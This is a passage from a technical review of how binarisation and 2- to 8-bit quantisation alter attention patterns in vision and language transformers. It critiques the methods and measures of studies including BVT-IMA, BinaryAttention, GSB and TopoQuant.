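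Li and colleagues name two causes, the first of which is a training problem. Like rounding, the sign function needs a substitute gradient. The usual substitute, the straight-through estimator, treats the function as a sloping line between −1 and 1 and as flat elsewhere, so query and key entries outside that range receive no gradient. Li and colleagues give each attention head a learned scale α, which widens the range to between −α and α.

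The second cause is called ranking disorder: the binary network orders tokens differently from the original. An added training penalty, ranking-aware distillation, is meant to correct this. The scale alone raised accuracy from 6.6 to 24.4 per cent, the penalty alone raised it to 12.5, and the two together raised it to 28.7.

So most of the recovery came from a component that can't reorder tokens by itself, because it multiplies all the scores in a head by the same positive factor. Doubling every score makes attention more concentrated, so Li and colleagues are mistaken when they write that softmax gives the same result with or without this factor. The factor could have helped by restoring the gradients, by changing the sharpness of attention, or both, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

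The penalty is also a weak test of the ranking diagnosis. As printed, its formula subtracts each query's attention weights from the next query's and compares these differences between the two networks, so it can be zero even when the order of tokens within a query changes. Suppose the original network's weights on two tokens are (0.6, 0.4) for one query and (0.5, 0.5) for the next, while the binary network's are (0.4, 0.6) and (0.3, 0.7). The differences are identical, so the penalty is zero, although the first query now attends most to the other token.

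Li and colleagues' starting point is also in doubt, because their equations apply the sign function to the attention weights as well as to queries, keys and values. Taken literally, the equations would set every attention weight to 1, as in the first binary BERT, and the order of the tokens could not affect the output. If the 6.6 per cent network worked that way, disordered rankings were not its main problem. The evidence for the disorder is a set of attention maps from the network's first block, in which the strong scores along the diagonal (each token's attention to itself) are distorted. They did not count how many tokens changed places.

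### GSB: erased patches

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GSB*, describe a failure that occurs even if the ranking is right. Their starting method divides each attention weight by a scale and rounds the result to 0 or 1, so a weight becomes 1 only if it exceeds half the scale. Both scales they tried caused problems.

One option is to use the mean attention weight as the scale. DeiT-Small, on which the binarised network is based, has 196 image patches and two class tokens, which gather information for the final label. The weights for one query sum to one, so their mean is 1/198, or about 0.005, and every weight above half the mean, about 0.0025, becomes 1. Early in training, attention is spread almost evenly, so nearly all weights become 1.

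The other option for the scale is the mean of the weights above 0.5. This mean must lie between 0.5 and 1, so the cut-off is above 0.25. Since the weights sum to one, at most three of the 198 tokens can have weights above the cut-off. At least 98.5 per cent of the weights therefore become 0, consistent with the almost 99 per cent that Gao and colleagues observed.

If no token passes the cut-off for some query, the whole row is zero, and so is the attention output for that patch. Gao and colleagues call this the vanishing feature problem and say that it often occurs when an image contains several similar patches, because the attention is divided among them and none gets a large enough weight. In a standard transformer, a residual connection then adds the patch's earlier vector to the output, so the patch keeps the information it already had but loses what attention would have added from elsewhere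 in the image.

GSB's repair adds extra levels to the ordinary cut-off. It marks the tokens whose weight exceeds set fractions of the largest weight in the row, for example 70 and 90 per cent, and adds a learned amount for each mark. As long as the largest weight is positive, the top token always gets a mark, so the row can't be all zeros. The attention is no longer strictly one-bit, because two kinds of mark let a weight take four values. The weights in a row still don't sum to one. DIDB-ViT, the 2025 network that rewrites attention in terms of differences between values, addresses this problem.

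### BVT-IMA: a look-up table for attention shifting

Wang and colleagues coined the term "attention shifting". In their heat maps from DeiT-Tiny, the brightest regions of several heads move to other parts of the image after binarisation. They suspect this happens because binary queries and keys have constant norms. Their repair, BVT-IMA, is meant to restore the information that the norms contained before binarisation.

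DeiT-Tiny has d = 64 entries per head, so a binary query and key have only 65 possible scores, one for each number n of agreeing signs. BVT-IMA gives every head a table with one learned factor γₙ for each of them. The network counts the agreements, looks up the factor and multiplies:

new score = α_q α_k (2n − d) · |γₙ|

The starting values of the table rest on the idea that a rare score contains more information. There are C(d, n) ways for two lists of d signs to agree in exactly n places, where C(d, n) is the binomial coefficient, so values of n near 32 are common and extreme values are rare. Wang and colleagues set

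γₙ = C(d, n)^(−m)

and choose m so that the factors are easy to train. For 64 entries, their rule gives m = 1/16. The table shows the result, leaving out the shared scales.

| Agreeing signs, n | Score, 2n − 64 | Starting factor | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 8 | 0.074 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 16 | 0.082 | 1.3 |
| 48 | 32 | 0.121 | 3.9 |
| 56 | 48 | 0.249 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 64 | 1 | 64 |

DeiT-Tiny's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was 86.81 per cent at full precision, 43.59 per cent after binarisation and 62.46 per cent with the tables. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, the figures were 75.11, 24.32 and 39.67 per cent. The larger DeiT-Small's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 66.41 to 75.77 per cent, compared with 71.10 per cent for GSB.

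Wang and colleagues also measured the attention shift directly, which none of the earlier studies had done. For a query i and two tokens j and t, they check whether the binary network ranks the two tokens in the same order as the full-precision network. If so, cᵢⱼₜ is 1, and otherwise 0. The consistent relative magnitude ratio (CRM) is the average over all combinations of the N tokens:

CRM = (1/N³) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₜ cᵢⱼₜ

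A random order would score about one half, so a ratio of 0.6 would be only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Ties, which are common between sign vectors, also score about one half if the sign function counts zero as positive. This is because the sum includes each tied pair twice, once in each order, and counts one of the two as correct.

The ratio gives all pairs equal weight, including pairs of background patches that receive almost no attention. If the most attended of 197 tokens fell to last place for some query and the others kept their order, the ratio for that query would drop by only about one percentage point. The CRM can therefore be high even when attention has shifted in the ways that matter most. Wang and colleagues' bar charts show higher ratios with the tables than without them for both DeiT-Tiny and DeiT-Small on CIFAR-100.

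### Does the table restore what the norms contained?

The improved ratio is evidence that BVT-IMA reduces the attention shift, but much weaker evidence that lost norms caused it, because the table's factors don't depend on the norms. If a long key and a short key each agree with the query in 40 entries, they get the same factor and the same score, whatever values the table learns in training.

The starting values don't reorder tokens either, because the new score in the table above rises steadily with n, including when scores are negative. They do change the spacing between scores. Typical scores shrink to about a thirteenth of their size while the score for perfect agreement stays the same, so exceptionally good matches stand out more. Training can later change the order, but the formula uses the absolute value of each factor, so positive scores can't become negative, and a key that agrees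 with the query in fewer than half of its entries can't overtake one that agrees in more than half.

Wang and colleagues ran a control in which the table started with ones instead of the binomial values, so that it had no effect at first but could learn any factors it needed. Accuracy rose from 43.59 to 46.04 per cent on CIFAR-100 and from 24.32 to 26.20 per cent on TinyImageNet. The two versions have the same number of learned factors and can represent the same set of tables, so 16.4 of the 18.9 points that BVT-IMA gained on CIFAR-100 depended on the starting values. The control shows, as Wang and colleagues argue, that the binomial values help. But if the network had mainly lacked a way to express missing information, the table of ones should have supplied much of that information too.

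A better explanation may be that the starting values make the network easier to train. That would fit Li and colleagues' results, in which a scale that revived the gradients accounted for most of the improvement. It would also explain the higher CRM, since a network that trains better could end up with queries and keys whose signs rank tokens more like the original. The published experiments don't show which property of the starting values matters. A useful control would divide all scores by 13 and leave out the table. If this recovered most of the 16.4 points, the binomial formula would have helped mainly by changing the scale of the scores.

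Giving each head its own table, instead of sharing one among all the heads in a layer, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only 0.3 points from 62.16 per cent.

### BinaryAttention: one-bit queries and keys alone

All the networks described so far binarised many other parts along with the queries and keys. Xiao and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of binary queries and keys with BinaryAttention, which reduces only those two to one bit. It uses 8 bits for attention weights and values and leaves the rest of the network at full precision. The networks start from trained DeiT weights and train for 300 more epochs with the binary operations in place.

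The losses were small, as the ImageNet accuracies show:

| Version | DeiT-Tiny | DeiT-Small | DeiT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 72.2 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Signs only | 71.95 | 79.59 | 81.10 |
| With scales | 72.42 | 79.81 | 81.33 |
| With scales and distillation | 72.44 | 79.97 | 81.99 |
| With scales, distillation and bias | 72.88 | 80.24 | 82.04 |

Using signs alone, without a scale or bias, lowered accuracy by 0.25, 0.21 and 0.70 points. The full method was more accurate than the original network at all three sizes. When Xiao and colleagues also rounded the linear layers to 8 bits, DeiT-Tiny still reached 72.61 per cent.

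The improvement doesn't show that binary attention is better than ordinary attention, because the original networks did not receive the extra 300 epochs, the distillation or the bias. Working out how much of the improvement these explain would require a full-precision network that received all three. The length of training matters. After 100 extra epochs, a version without the bias reached 71.98, 79.44 and 81.80 per cent, level with the baseline or below it.

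The bias also makes it harder to draw conclusions about attention. It is a learned number added to each score before softmax, and in these tests it depended only on the relative positions of the two patches. It can therefore change the ranking of tokens only according to their location. A network could use it to favour neighbouring patches and gain accuracy without recovering any of the content-based preferences lost by keeping only signs. Xiao and colleagues added the bias because they expected signs alone to flatten attention. It improved results by 0.44 points for DeiT-Tiny and 0.05 for the larger DeiT-Base.

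### Why the results differ so much

Three of the studies test DeiT-Tiny on ImageNet, so their results can be compared. "Binarised" refers to each study's own starting method and "repaired" to its full method.

| Study | What has one bit | What has more | Full precision | Binarised | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Weights and activations in all transformer blocks | First and last layers | 72.2 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
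| Wang and colleagues | The same | First and last layers (8 bits) | 74.48 | 21.68 | 30.03 |
| Wang and colleagues, second version | The same, except feed-forward activations | Feed-forward activations as well | 74.48 | not given | 43.99 |
| Xiao and colleagues | Queries and keys | Everything else (8 bits or more) | 72.2 | 71.95 | 72.88 |

The experiments differ most in how much of the network they reduce to one bit. The amount of retraining doesn't explain the gap, since Li and colleagues trained for 300 epochs, Wang and colleagues for two stages of 150, and Xiao and colleagues for 300. Distillation doesn't explain it either, because BinaryAttention reached 71.95 per cent without any.

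Part of the damage lies outside attention. Leaving the feed-forward activations at full precision raised BVT-IMA's accuracy by 14 points on DeiT-Tiny and by 11 points on DeiT-Base (from 62.65 to 74.06 per cent). BiViT, a 2023 method distinct from the similarly named Bi-ViT, adapts the binary attention weights to the long tail of the softmax output and also leaves these activations at full precision. Wang and colleagues list its accuracy as 37.90 per cent on DeiT-Tiny and 69.60 per cent on DeiT-Base. The same choice affects the accuracy reported for BiBERT's method on DeiT-Base, which is 67.50 per cent in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where the feed-forward activations have full precision, and 24.5 per cent in Li and colleagues' comparison, where they have one bit.

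The rest of the damage comes from the attention module, but not necessarily from reducing queries and keys to their signs. In Li and colleagues' short runs, making the whole attention module binary cut accuracy to 4.4 per cent, even with the feed-forward network intact. Besides the queries and keys, that module's values, attention weights, inputs and learned weights were also one-bit. BinaryAttention keeps those other four at 8 bits or more and loses less than a point of accuracy. The comparison is not controlled, because the training set-ups also differ, but it suggests that the large losses in fully binary networks came mostly from the other one-bit parts, from poor gradients, or from both together. It also suggests that a network can adapt to losing the norms of its queries and keys if it has enough precision elsewhere.

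### How much of the original attention remains

A binarised transformer could adapt to the loss of norms without attending to the same tokens as before. A repair that restores accuracy shows that the network can give the right answers after retraining, but retraining can change which patches it uses. Low accuracy doesn't prove that attention has shifted either, because the fault may be in the values or the feed-forward network. Average performance can also rise while some scores fall. In an object detection test with DeiT-Tiny, BinaryAttention raised the average precision from 41.11 to 41.29 and the score for small objects from 23.50 to 23.99, but the score for large objects fell from 56.56 to 55.81. With DeiT-Small, the scores for small and large objects both rose, so the trade-off is not a general rule.

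Xiao and colleagues compared attention patterns directly in two layers of DeiT-Base. Besides the top-100 overlaps of 77 and 73 per cent, they report that the binary and full-precision patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.92 in layer 0 and 0.87 in layer 6. They conclude that the method preserves the key relationships between tokens.

The overlap looks less impressive when compared with chance. Xiao and colleagues don't give the number of tokens for this test, but the accuracies they report in the same set of experiments are for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which give 197 tokens including the class token. If this test used the same size, chance alone would give an overlap of 51 per cent, and the measured overlaps would be 54 and 45 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. (Some of their other tests use 384-pixel images, which would give 577 tokens and a chance overlap of 17 per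 cent.) A list that contains half the image also can't show whether the five or ten most attended patches are still the same.

Cosine similarity also has a high chance level, because attention weights are never negative. The expected cosine between two unrelated patterns is about 0.8 if the standard deviation of the weights is half their mean, and 0.5 if it equals the mean. How far 0.87 is above chance therefore depends on how concentrated the attention was, which Xiao and colleagues don't report.

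Their relative L1 distances, 0.48 and 0.74, are easier to interpret. Relative L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences between two patterns, divided by the sum of the original pattern. For weights that sum to one, half this distance is the share of attention that has moved, which would be 24 per cent in layer 0 and 37 per cent in layer 6. But the root-mean-square errors in the same comparison, 0.42 and 0.51, are too large for ordinary attention weights, which can't differ by more than 0.1 on that measure over 197 tokens. Xiao and colleagues must have either normalised the error or computed it on something other than attention weights. In the second case, the estimate of how much attention moved would not apply.

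Some of this change may not come from binarisation. A full-precision DeiT-Base trained for another 300 epochs would also attend somewhat differently, and its overlap with the original would give the noise floor for this comparison. Binarisation would account for little of the shift in layer 0 if that overlap were 80 per cent, but for most of it if the overlap were 95 per cent.

To test whether the missing norms contribute to the shift, an experimenter could take the signs from a trained network, multiply each key's binary scores by that key's original norm, and count how many of the originally most attended tokens return to the top. The control would repeat this with the norms shuffled among the keys. If the true norms brought back clearly more tokens than the shuffled ones, the missing norms would be a cause of the shift. The success of BVT-IMA's table and BinaryAttention's position bias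 can't settle the question, because neither includes the norm of the individual key.

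## Measurements of attention patterns in models quantised to 2 to 8 bits

Rounding to between 2 and 8 bits can cause an attention shift even though, unlike binarisation, it does not give all queries and keys the same norm. Researchers have compared attention before and after rounding in image classifiers, video generators, language models and a robot controller. The changes are mostly small down to about 5 bits and large at 2 bits. In between, their size depends on the quantiser and the measure. In most of these experiments, the researchers rounded a trained network without retraining it, so further training can't explain the changes, though it might in the binary networks.

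### Image classifiers: bright spots that move

*Post-Training Quantization for Vision Transformer* (2021) uses a ranking loss to help choose rounding steps. The loss penalises changes in the relative order of pairs of attention weights, but it does not measure how far attention moves at a given bit width.

*Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026) examines attention maps directly. Kuang and Wong applied the post-training quantisation method RepQ-ViT to four small networks with the same architecture but different training. Two use DeiT3, a later training recipe for the DeiT design. One DeiT3 network was trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual set with 1,000 classes, and the other was trained first on the larger ImageNet-22k. The table gives the four networks' accuracy on ImageNet-1k in per cent, averaged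 over three runs, with W for weights and A for activations.

| Network | Full precision | W8A8 | W6A6 | W4A8 | W8A4 | W4A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3, ImageNet-22k | 82.70 | 82.59 | 81.38 | 73.49 | 76.29 | 65.29 |
| DeiT3, ImageNet-1k | 81.30 | 81.21 | 80.14 | 74.77 | 74.05 | 66.87 |
| ViT, ImageNet-22k | 81.34 | 81.15 | 80.27 | 75.48 | 73.17 | 64.81 |
| DeiT, ImageNet-1k | 79.79 | 79.71 | 78.83 | 74.83 | 73.37 | 67.93 |

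The maps of both DeiT3 networks contain bright spots in parts of the photograph that have no obvious connection to the label. Kuang and Wong interpret these as high-norm tokens, which are patches whose vectors grow much longer than those of other patches inside the network. Earlier work they cite found that such tokens hold information about the whole image. These maps do not test the theory about key norms, because the norm here is that of the token's own vector, not its key.

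At 4 bits, the bright spots in the attention maps moved across the image in the DeiT3 trained on ImageNet-1k and stayed in place in the other DeiT3. The evidence is a comparison by eye of the maps for two photographs, one from ImageNet and one from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures. Kuang and Wong made the maps with attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers together. They discarded the lowest 90 per cent of the values and kept the maximum over the heads. With these settings, a change in a single head can create a bright spot, and a patch that falls just below the cut-off disappears, so a small change in attention can look large.

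Kuang and Wong also tested out-of-distribution detection, the ability to recognise images unlike those in the training set. They took a low probability for the top class as a sign that an image was unfamiliar. Between full precision and 4 bits, the DeiT3 with the stable spots lost 19.2 points on this test, and the one with the moving spots lost 12.0. These figures show only that the network whose spots moved lost less, which is a weaker claim than Kuang and Wong's statement that the movement did not hinder detection.

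Their tentative explanation is that the stable tokens kept their information while other patches lost theirs, because very long vectors act as outliers on the rounding grid. The accuracy figures don't fit this well. With 4-bit activations and 8-bit weights, the DeiT3 with the stable spots lost 6.4 points, while the other lost 7.3. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it lost 9.2 points against 6.5, so its extra loss came from rounding the weights. Detection could behave differently from classification, but testing the outlier explanation would require measuring the norms directly. The two networks also differ in how long they were trained and how their training images were altered, so the larger dataset may not be the cause.

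### Video generators: rounding combined with sparse attention

*QuantSparse* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an "amplified attention shift" in transformers that generate video. The experiments use Wan2.1 and HunyuanVideo, with 1.3 to 14 billion weights, mostly quantised to 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations or to 6 bits for both. The method combines quantisation with sparse attention, which skips most pairs of tokens to save time.

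Skipping tokens raises the attention weights of the remaining tokens without changing their order. If three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the network drops the last, the other two rise to 0.74 and 0.26. Rounding can then reorder the remaining tokens. Feng and colleagues argue that the errors from skipping and rounding reinforce each other. Their formula writes the total change as the sum of the two separate changes and a remainder, but it limits only the remainder's size, not its sign. The remainder could therefore reduce the total, so the evidence for amplification comes from their measurements.

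Feng and colleagues quantised the smallest Wan2.1 model to 6-bit weights and activations with Q-VDiT, an existing quantiser. It scored 75.2 on an automatic measure of video quality, compared with 73.1 at full precision. Adding a sparse method that kept 40 per cent of the token pairs lowered the score to 55.9. Feng and colleagues' own method, QuantSparse, scored 78.4 with the same share of pairs.

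The quantised model generated a different video from the original model, even when the quality was good. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares two videos pixel by pixel, was 12.1 decibels between the Q-VDiT output and the original model's, even with full attention. This is a typical error of a quarter of the brightness range. QuantSparse raised the ratio to 15.5 decibels, an error of about a sixth of the range.

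Part of QuantSparse adjusts the quantiser so that attention matches the original. It compares attention on a coarse version of the token grid, and in full detail for a few tokens, because fewer than a tenth of the tokens dominated attention in the head that Feng and colleagues examined. They select the tokens that receive the most attention but compare how those tokens attend to others, so the detailed comparison does not directly check whether the rest of the video still attends to them. A second component corrects the output of sparse attention using errors stored from earlier generation steps. This correction could also explain the better videos, so they are not a clean test of whether restoring attention helps.

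### Language models: the three most attended tokens

The most detailed counts of changed tokens come from language models. *TopoQuant* (Rababah, Qamar et al., 2026) tested four models in eight formats of llama.cpp, a program for running compressed language models. These formats round the weights, and the digit in each format's name gives its nominal number of bits. For 500 questions from each of three multiple-choice tests, the study averaged the attention from the prompt's last token over the heads in every layer. It then listed the three other tokens that received the most attention, excluding special tokens such as the marker that opens the text. The table shows the intersection-over-union between the compressed models' lists and the original model's lists for ARC, a test of school science.

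| Format | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Q6_K | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Q5_K | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Q4_K | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Q4_0 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Q3_K | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Q2_K | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

With lists of three, a single changed token lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, because the lists then share two of four distinct tokens. The largest change in this table, Mistral's 0.66 at Q2_K, means that on average between 2.0 and 2.3 of the three tokens stayed the same. Two random lists from a 50-token prompt would share an average of 0.18 tokens. These scores are averaged over heads, so individual heads may have changed more.

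Rababah and colleagues write that agreement typically exceeds 0.98 from 8 to 5 bits, but the Llama models score far below this at every precision. Their scores barely change between 8 and 5 bits, so rounding is unlikely to have caused most of the disagreement. A more likely cause is a difference in how the original and converted models process the prompt, for example in how they encode positions. Running an unrounded model through the same conversion would show how high agreement is without rounding. If it is about 0.75 for Llama-3.2-3B, rounding accounts for the fall from 0.75 to 0.61.

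These results are evidence of an attention shift, but top-k overlap can't detect flattening. Averaging over heads can also hide shifts, since a gain in one head may cancel a loss in another. The omitted opening marker is often among the most attended tokens, so the lists may cover only a small share of attention.

Rababah and colleagues also tried to predict the agreement without running the model on any text. They treat each weight matrix as a cloud of points, record the distances at which neighbouring points join into clusters, and compare these distances before and after rounding. For Llama-3.1-8B the analysis took 14 to 21 minutes, while running the ARC test took over 75 minutes. But the cloud measures alone explained at most 41 per cent of the variation in agreement. Bit widths and layer depth explained up to 75 per cent, and adding the cloud measures to them raised this to as much as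 85 per cent. That improvement may partly reflect the difference between the Llama models and the others, because the listed model features do not include the model's identity, which the cloud measures could reveal indirectly.

### Flatter attention at 2 bits

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, measured how concentrated attention is. They rounded the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with GPTQ, a widely used post-training method, and tested the model on short factual prompts such as "The capital of [X] is". The full-precision model answered 7,777 of these correctly. The 4-bit model answered 5,661 of those correctly, and the 2-bit model's accuracy fell to zero.

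The first measure is attention entropy divided by its maximum for the number of tokens, so 1 means perfectly even attention. On the 2,116 prompts that the 4-bit model failed, its entropy was only slightly higher than the original model's. At 2 bits, attention flattened, with high entropy in every layer.

The second measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original attention weights P and the quantised ones Q:

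JSD = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

Here D(P‖M) = Σⱼ Pⱼ log₂(Pⱼ/Mⱼ), and the result is 0 for identical patterns and 1 for patterns with no tokens in common. Zhou and colleagues computed it for the last token of the subject, such as the end of a country's name. The result rose sharply at 2 bits, which they take as proof that attention had moved.

Flattening alone also raises the divergence. If weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 become almost equal but keep their order, the divergence is about 0.10. If the first two tokens swap weights instead, it is about 0.15. High divergence and high entropy together therefore show that attention became flatter, but not how many tokens changed places. Counting the top tokens, as Rababah and colleagues did, would show that.

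The flat attention may be as much a result of the failure as its cause. When Zhou and colleagues rounded only the first layer to 2 bits, accuracy on the 5,661 easier prompts fell from 100 to 65.5 per cent. Rounding the first six layers reduced it to 2.5 per cent, even though all later layers kept full precision. In a fully 2-bit model, the later layers compute their queries and keys from vectors that have already lost most of the relevant information.

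### Measures that cannot show a reordering

In *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) found that quantising a language model to 4 bits barely changed how much attention it pays to its prompt while generating text. "Cognitive fatigue" is their term for how generated text deteriorates as it gets longer. They compared 16-bit weights with NF4, a 4-bit format designed for normally distributed weights, using the same prompts and random seeds. Their default model is OPT-2.7B, and they repeated the comparison over 100 generated tokens on the question-answering datasets HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

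The measure is the total attention that the last layer gives to the first 64 tokens of the prompt, averaged over heads. This total does not show how attention is distributed among those tokens. If three words receive 0.3, 0.1 and 0 of the attention before rounding and 0, 0.1 and 0.3 afterwards, the total is 0.4 both times. The total also includes the first token, and if that token absorbs much of the attention, the total can stay stable even when attention to the other tokens changes. The result rules out a large movement of attention from the prompt to the model's own recent output, but not a shift within the prompt.

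Marwah and colleagues did find that the entropy of the model's next-word predictions, which is different from attention entropy, fell lower and varied more at 4 bits. This part of the comparison is less reliable because they reconstructed the 4-bit entropy curve from summary statistics after a plotting error.

In one robot controller, rounding the model's weights changed the output of attention but may not have changed the attention weights. Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026), in *Quantizing in the Loop*, studied π₀.₅, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. One part of the model processes the images and text, and a smaller part, the action expert, reads the result through attention. They rounded the weights of both parts to 2 bits with a quantiser called QTIP, gave the original and rounded models the same inputs from one episode, and recorded the action expert's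 attention output at each of 19 steps. Rounding shifted this output by nearly the same offset at every step.

The readout is the sum of the value vectors weighted by attention, and a constant offset is what an error in the values alone would produce. If rounding adds the same vector b to every value, then

Σⱼ Pⱼ (vⱼ + b) = Σⱼ Pⱼ vⱼ + b

because the attention weights sum to one. The offset is b whatever the robot attends to. A shift towards one particular token could also cause an offset, but it would have to be similar at all 19 steps. Combining the quantised attention weights with the original values, and then the reverse, would separate the two causes.

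The displacement did little harm in ordinary conditions. The 2-bit model completed 97.6 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, compared with 96.4 per cent at full precision. When Chen and colleagues changed the camera angle or the robot's starting position, it completed 72.6 per cent, compared with 76.5 per cent at full precision. Their repair, LoopQ, first recalibrates the quantiser on situations that arise when the 2-bit model controls the robot, then trains a few remaining parameters to match the full-precision model's readout and movements. It halved the distance between the two models' readouts and raised success under the changed conditions to 74.9 per cent. In another robot model, GR00T N1.7, matching the readout alone added 1.1 points after recalibration, so there is only modest direct evidence that the readout error matters.

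### Same score, different answers

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) tested the same four language models and llama.cpp formats by comparing answers instead of attention. Its measure, correctness agreement, is the share of questions that both the original and the quantised model answer correctly. Two models that each have 60 per cent accuracy can have a correctness agreement anywhere between 20 and 60 per cent, depending on how many of the same questions they answer correctly.

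The highest value they report is 68.2 per cent, for Mistral-7B on ARC with the 6-bit format. They infer that 31.8 per cent of decisions flipped, but that figure includes questions that both models got wrong. The original model answered 80.8 per cent correctly and the quantised model 71.0 per cent. So 12.6 per cent of answers went from right to wrong, 2.8 per cent went from wrong to right, and 16.4 per cent were wrong in both models. Correctness therefore changed on 15.4 per cent of the questions, about half the stated rate, although the two models may also have given different wrong answers.

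Much of this change probably did not come from rounding. Mistral's accuracy had already fallen to 71.0 per cent at 8 bits and was 71.2 per cent at 4 bits (Q4_K). Vicuna's accuracy rose from 59.4 to 69.9 per cent at 8 bits. Accuracy shifted this much at 8 bits and then barely changed down to 4 bits, which suggests that the original and quantised models ran under different conditions. The attention counts support this, since Mistral's top three tokens on ARC were almost unchanged at 8 bits.

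On WinoGrande, a test with two possible answers per question, agreement was low because the models were close to guessing. Vicuna scored 52 per cent both before and after 6-bit quantisation, with a correctness agreement of 29.4 per cent. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on 27 per cent. Correctness agreement can detect changes that accuracy misses, but, like an attention map, it has to be compared with a noise floor. It also can't show whether a changed answer came from a change in attention.

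### Are queries and keys the weak point?

In both studies, Rababah and colleagues conclude that rounding disturbs the query and key matrices more than the value matrices. *The Illusion of Equivalency* bases this on statistics of the weights, such as how skewed their distribution is and how far it diverges from the original. *TopoQuant* bases it on the clouds of points. At 3 and 2 bits, the changes were largest for queries and keys.

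The formats may explain this, as Rababah and colleagues acknowledge in *TopoQuant*. The K formats store the value matrices with more bits than the number in their names: 6 bits in Q4_K, 5 in Q3_K and 4 in Q2_K. In the older formats, such as Q4_0, all the matrices kept nearly the same statistics as in the original. The divergence measure is also a poor gauge of damage. It exceeded 5 for queries and keys at 3 bits but was only about 0.75 at 2 bits, where the models predicted text much worse.

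Zhou and colleagues tested the parts more directly by rounding one at a time to the same number of bits and leaving the rest at full precision. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the prompts that each fully 4-bit model failed.

| Part rounded | Llama-3.1-8B, 2 bits | Llama-3.1-8B, 4 bits | Mistral-7B, 4 bits | Qwen3-8B, 4 bits | Gemma-2-9B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 48.9 | 89.7 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 76.1 |
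| Values | 21.1 | 54.4 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 61.1 |
| Whole attention module | 9.4 | 53.9 | 61.9 | 46.9 | 52.3 |
| Feed-forward network | 0.0 | 38.0 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 54.1 |

Rounding the values did more damage than rounding the queries and keys in every column, though only slightly more in Qwen3. The query and key matrices affect the output only by changing the attention weights, so the first row comes closest to isolating the harm from changed attention. At 4 bits that harm was small in Llama and Mistral, even on prompts chosen because quantisation had made the models fail on them. At 2 bits, rounding the queries and keys lost half of the answers, and rounding only the feed-forward network lost all of them. A large change in the query and key weights is therefore weak evidence that attention fails first.

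### Where attention starts to change

The studies place the point of clear change at different bit widths.

| Study | What is rounded | Measure | Little change at | Clear change at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuang and Wong | Weights and activations | Attention maps, by eye | 4 bits (DeiT3, ImageNet-22k) | 4 bits (DeiT3, ImageNet-1k) |
| Rababah and colleagues | Weights | Top three tokens | 8 to 5 bits | 3 and 2 bits |
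| Zhou and colleagues | Weights | Entropy and divergence | 4 bits | 2 bits |
| Marwah and colleagues | Weights | Total attention to the prompt | 4 bits | not tested below 4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights | Output of attention | not tested above 2 | 2 bits |

Larger rounding errors could explain a steep fall between 4 and 2 bits without any new mechanism. Over the same range, the steps of an evenly spaced grid are five times as wide at 2 bits as at 4. If the errors at 4 bits are somewhat smaller than the typical gap between the leading scores, the errors at 2 bits will be much larger than that gap. Zhou and colleagues argue that the 2-bit failure differs in kind, because the repairs that helped at 4 bits did nothing at 2. Keeping the first two layers of Llama at 8 bits, for example, restored 67.9 per cent of the answers that the 4-bit model had lost. But the same pattern would appear if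 the repairs worked only when errors were below a certain size.

The choice of quantiser can matter as much as the number of bits. When Chen and colleagues rounded π₀.₅ to 2 bits with three existing methods, the model completed 51.5 per cent of LIBERO tasks with AWQ, 70.0 with GPTQ and 97.6 with QTIP. In the counts of top tokens, Mistral's agreement on WinoGrande was 0.91 with the 4-bit format Q4_K but 0.84 with Q4_0, the same as with the 3-bit Q3_K. At 2 bits, Llama-3.1-8B recalled almost no facts after GPTQ, while its Q2_K version answered 62.8 per cent of ARC questions correctly, compared with 64.2 at 8 bits. ARC is multiple-choice and the easier test, but Q2_K also keeps some matrices at higher precision.

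Rounding activations as well as weights tends to raise the threshold. When Kuang and Wong rounded both to 4 bits, the image classifiers lost 12 to 17 points. The loss was 5 to 9 points with 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations. The threshold also depends on the measure, since top-k overlap and entropy respond to different changes. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular model, quantiser and measure, and a statement such as "attention is safe at 4 bits" is incomplete unless it names all three.

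### Whether the newly attended tokens were irrelevant

None of these comparisons shows that a quantised model attended to irrelevant tokens instead of relevant ones. The image study comes closest, because the spots that moved lie in areas that look unimportant. But the full-precision model also had spots in such areas, so rounding moved them but did not create them. If the spots hold information about the whole image, we can also infer little from their position about what the network gains from them. The counts for language models show that the top tokens changed, but not which tokens were needed for a correct answer.

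Zhou and colleagues also set the internal vector at one token and layer to zero and recorded how far the probability of the correct answer fell. Both the original and the 4-bit model depended on the last token of the subject in the early layers, even for prompts that the 4-bit model answered wrongly. This is evidence that 4-bit rounding weakened the use of the relevant token without making the model rely on a different token.

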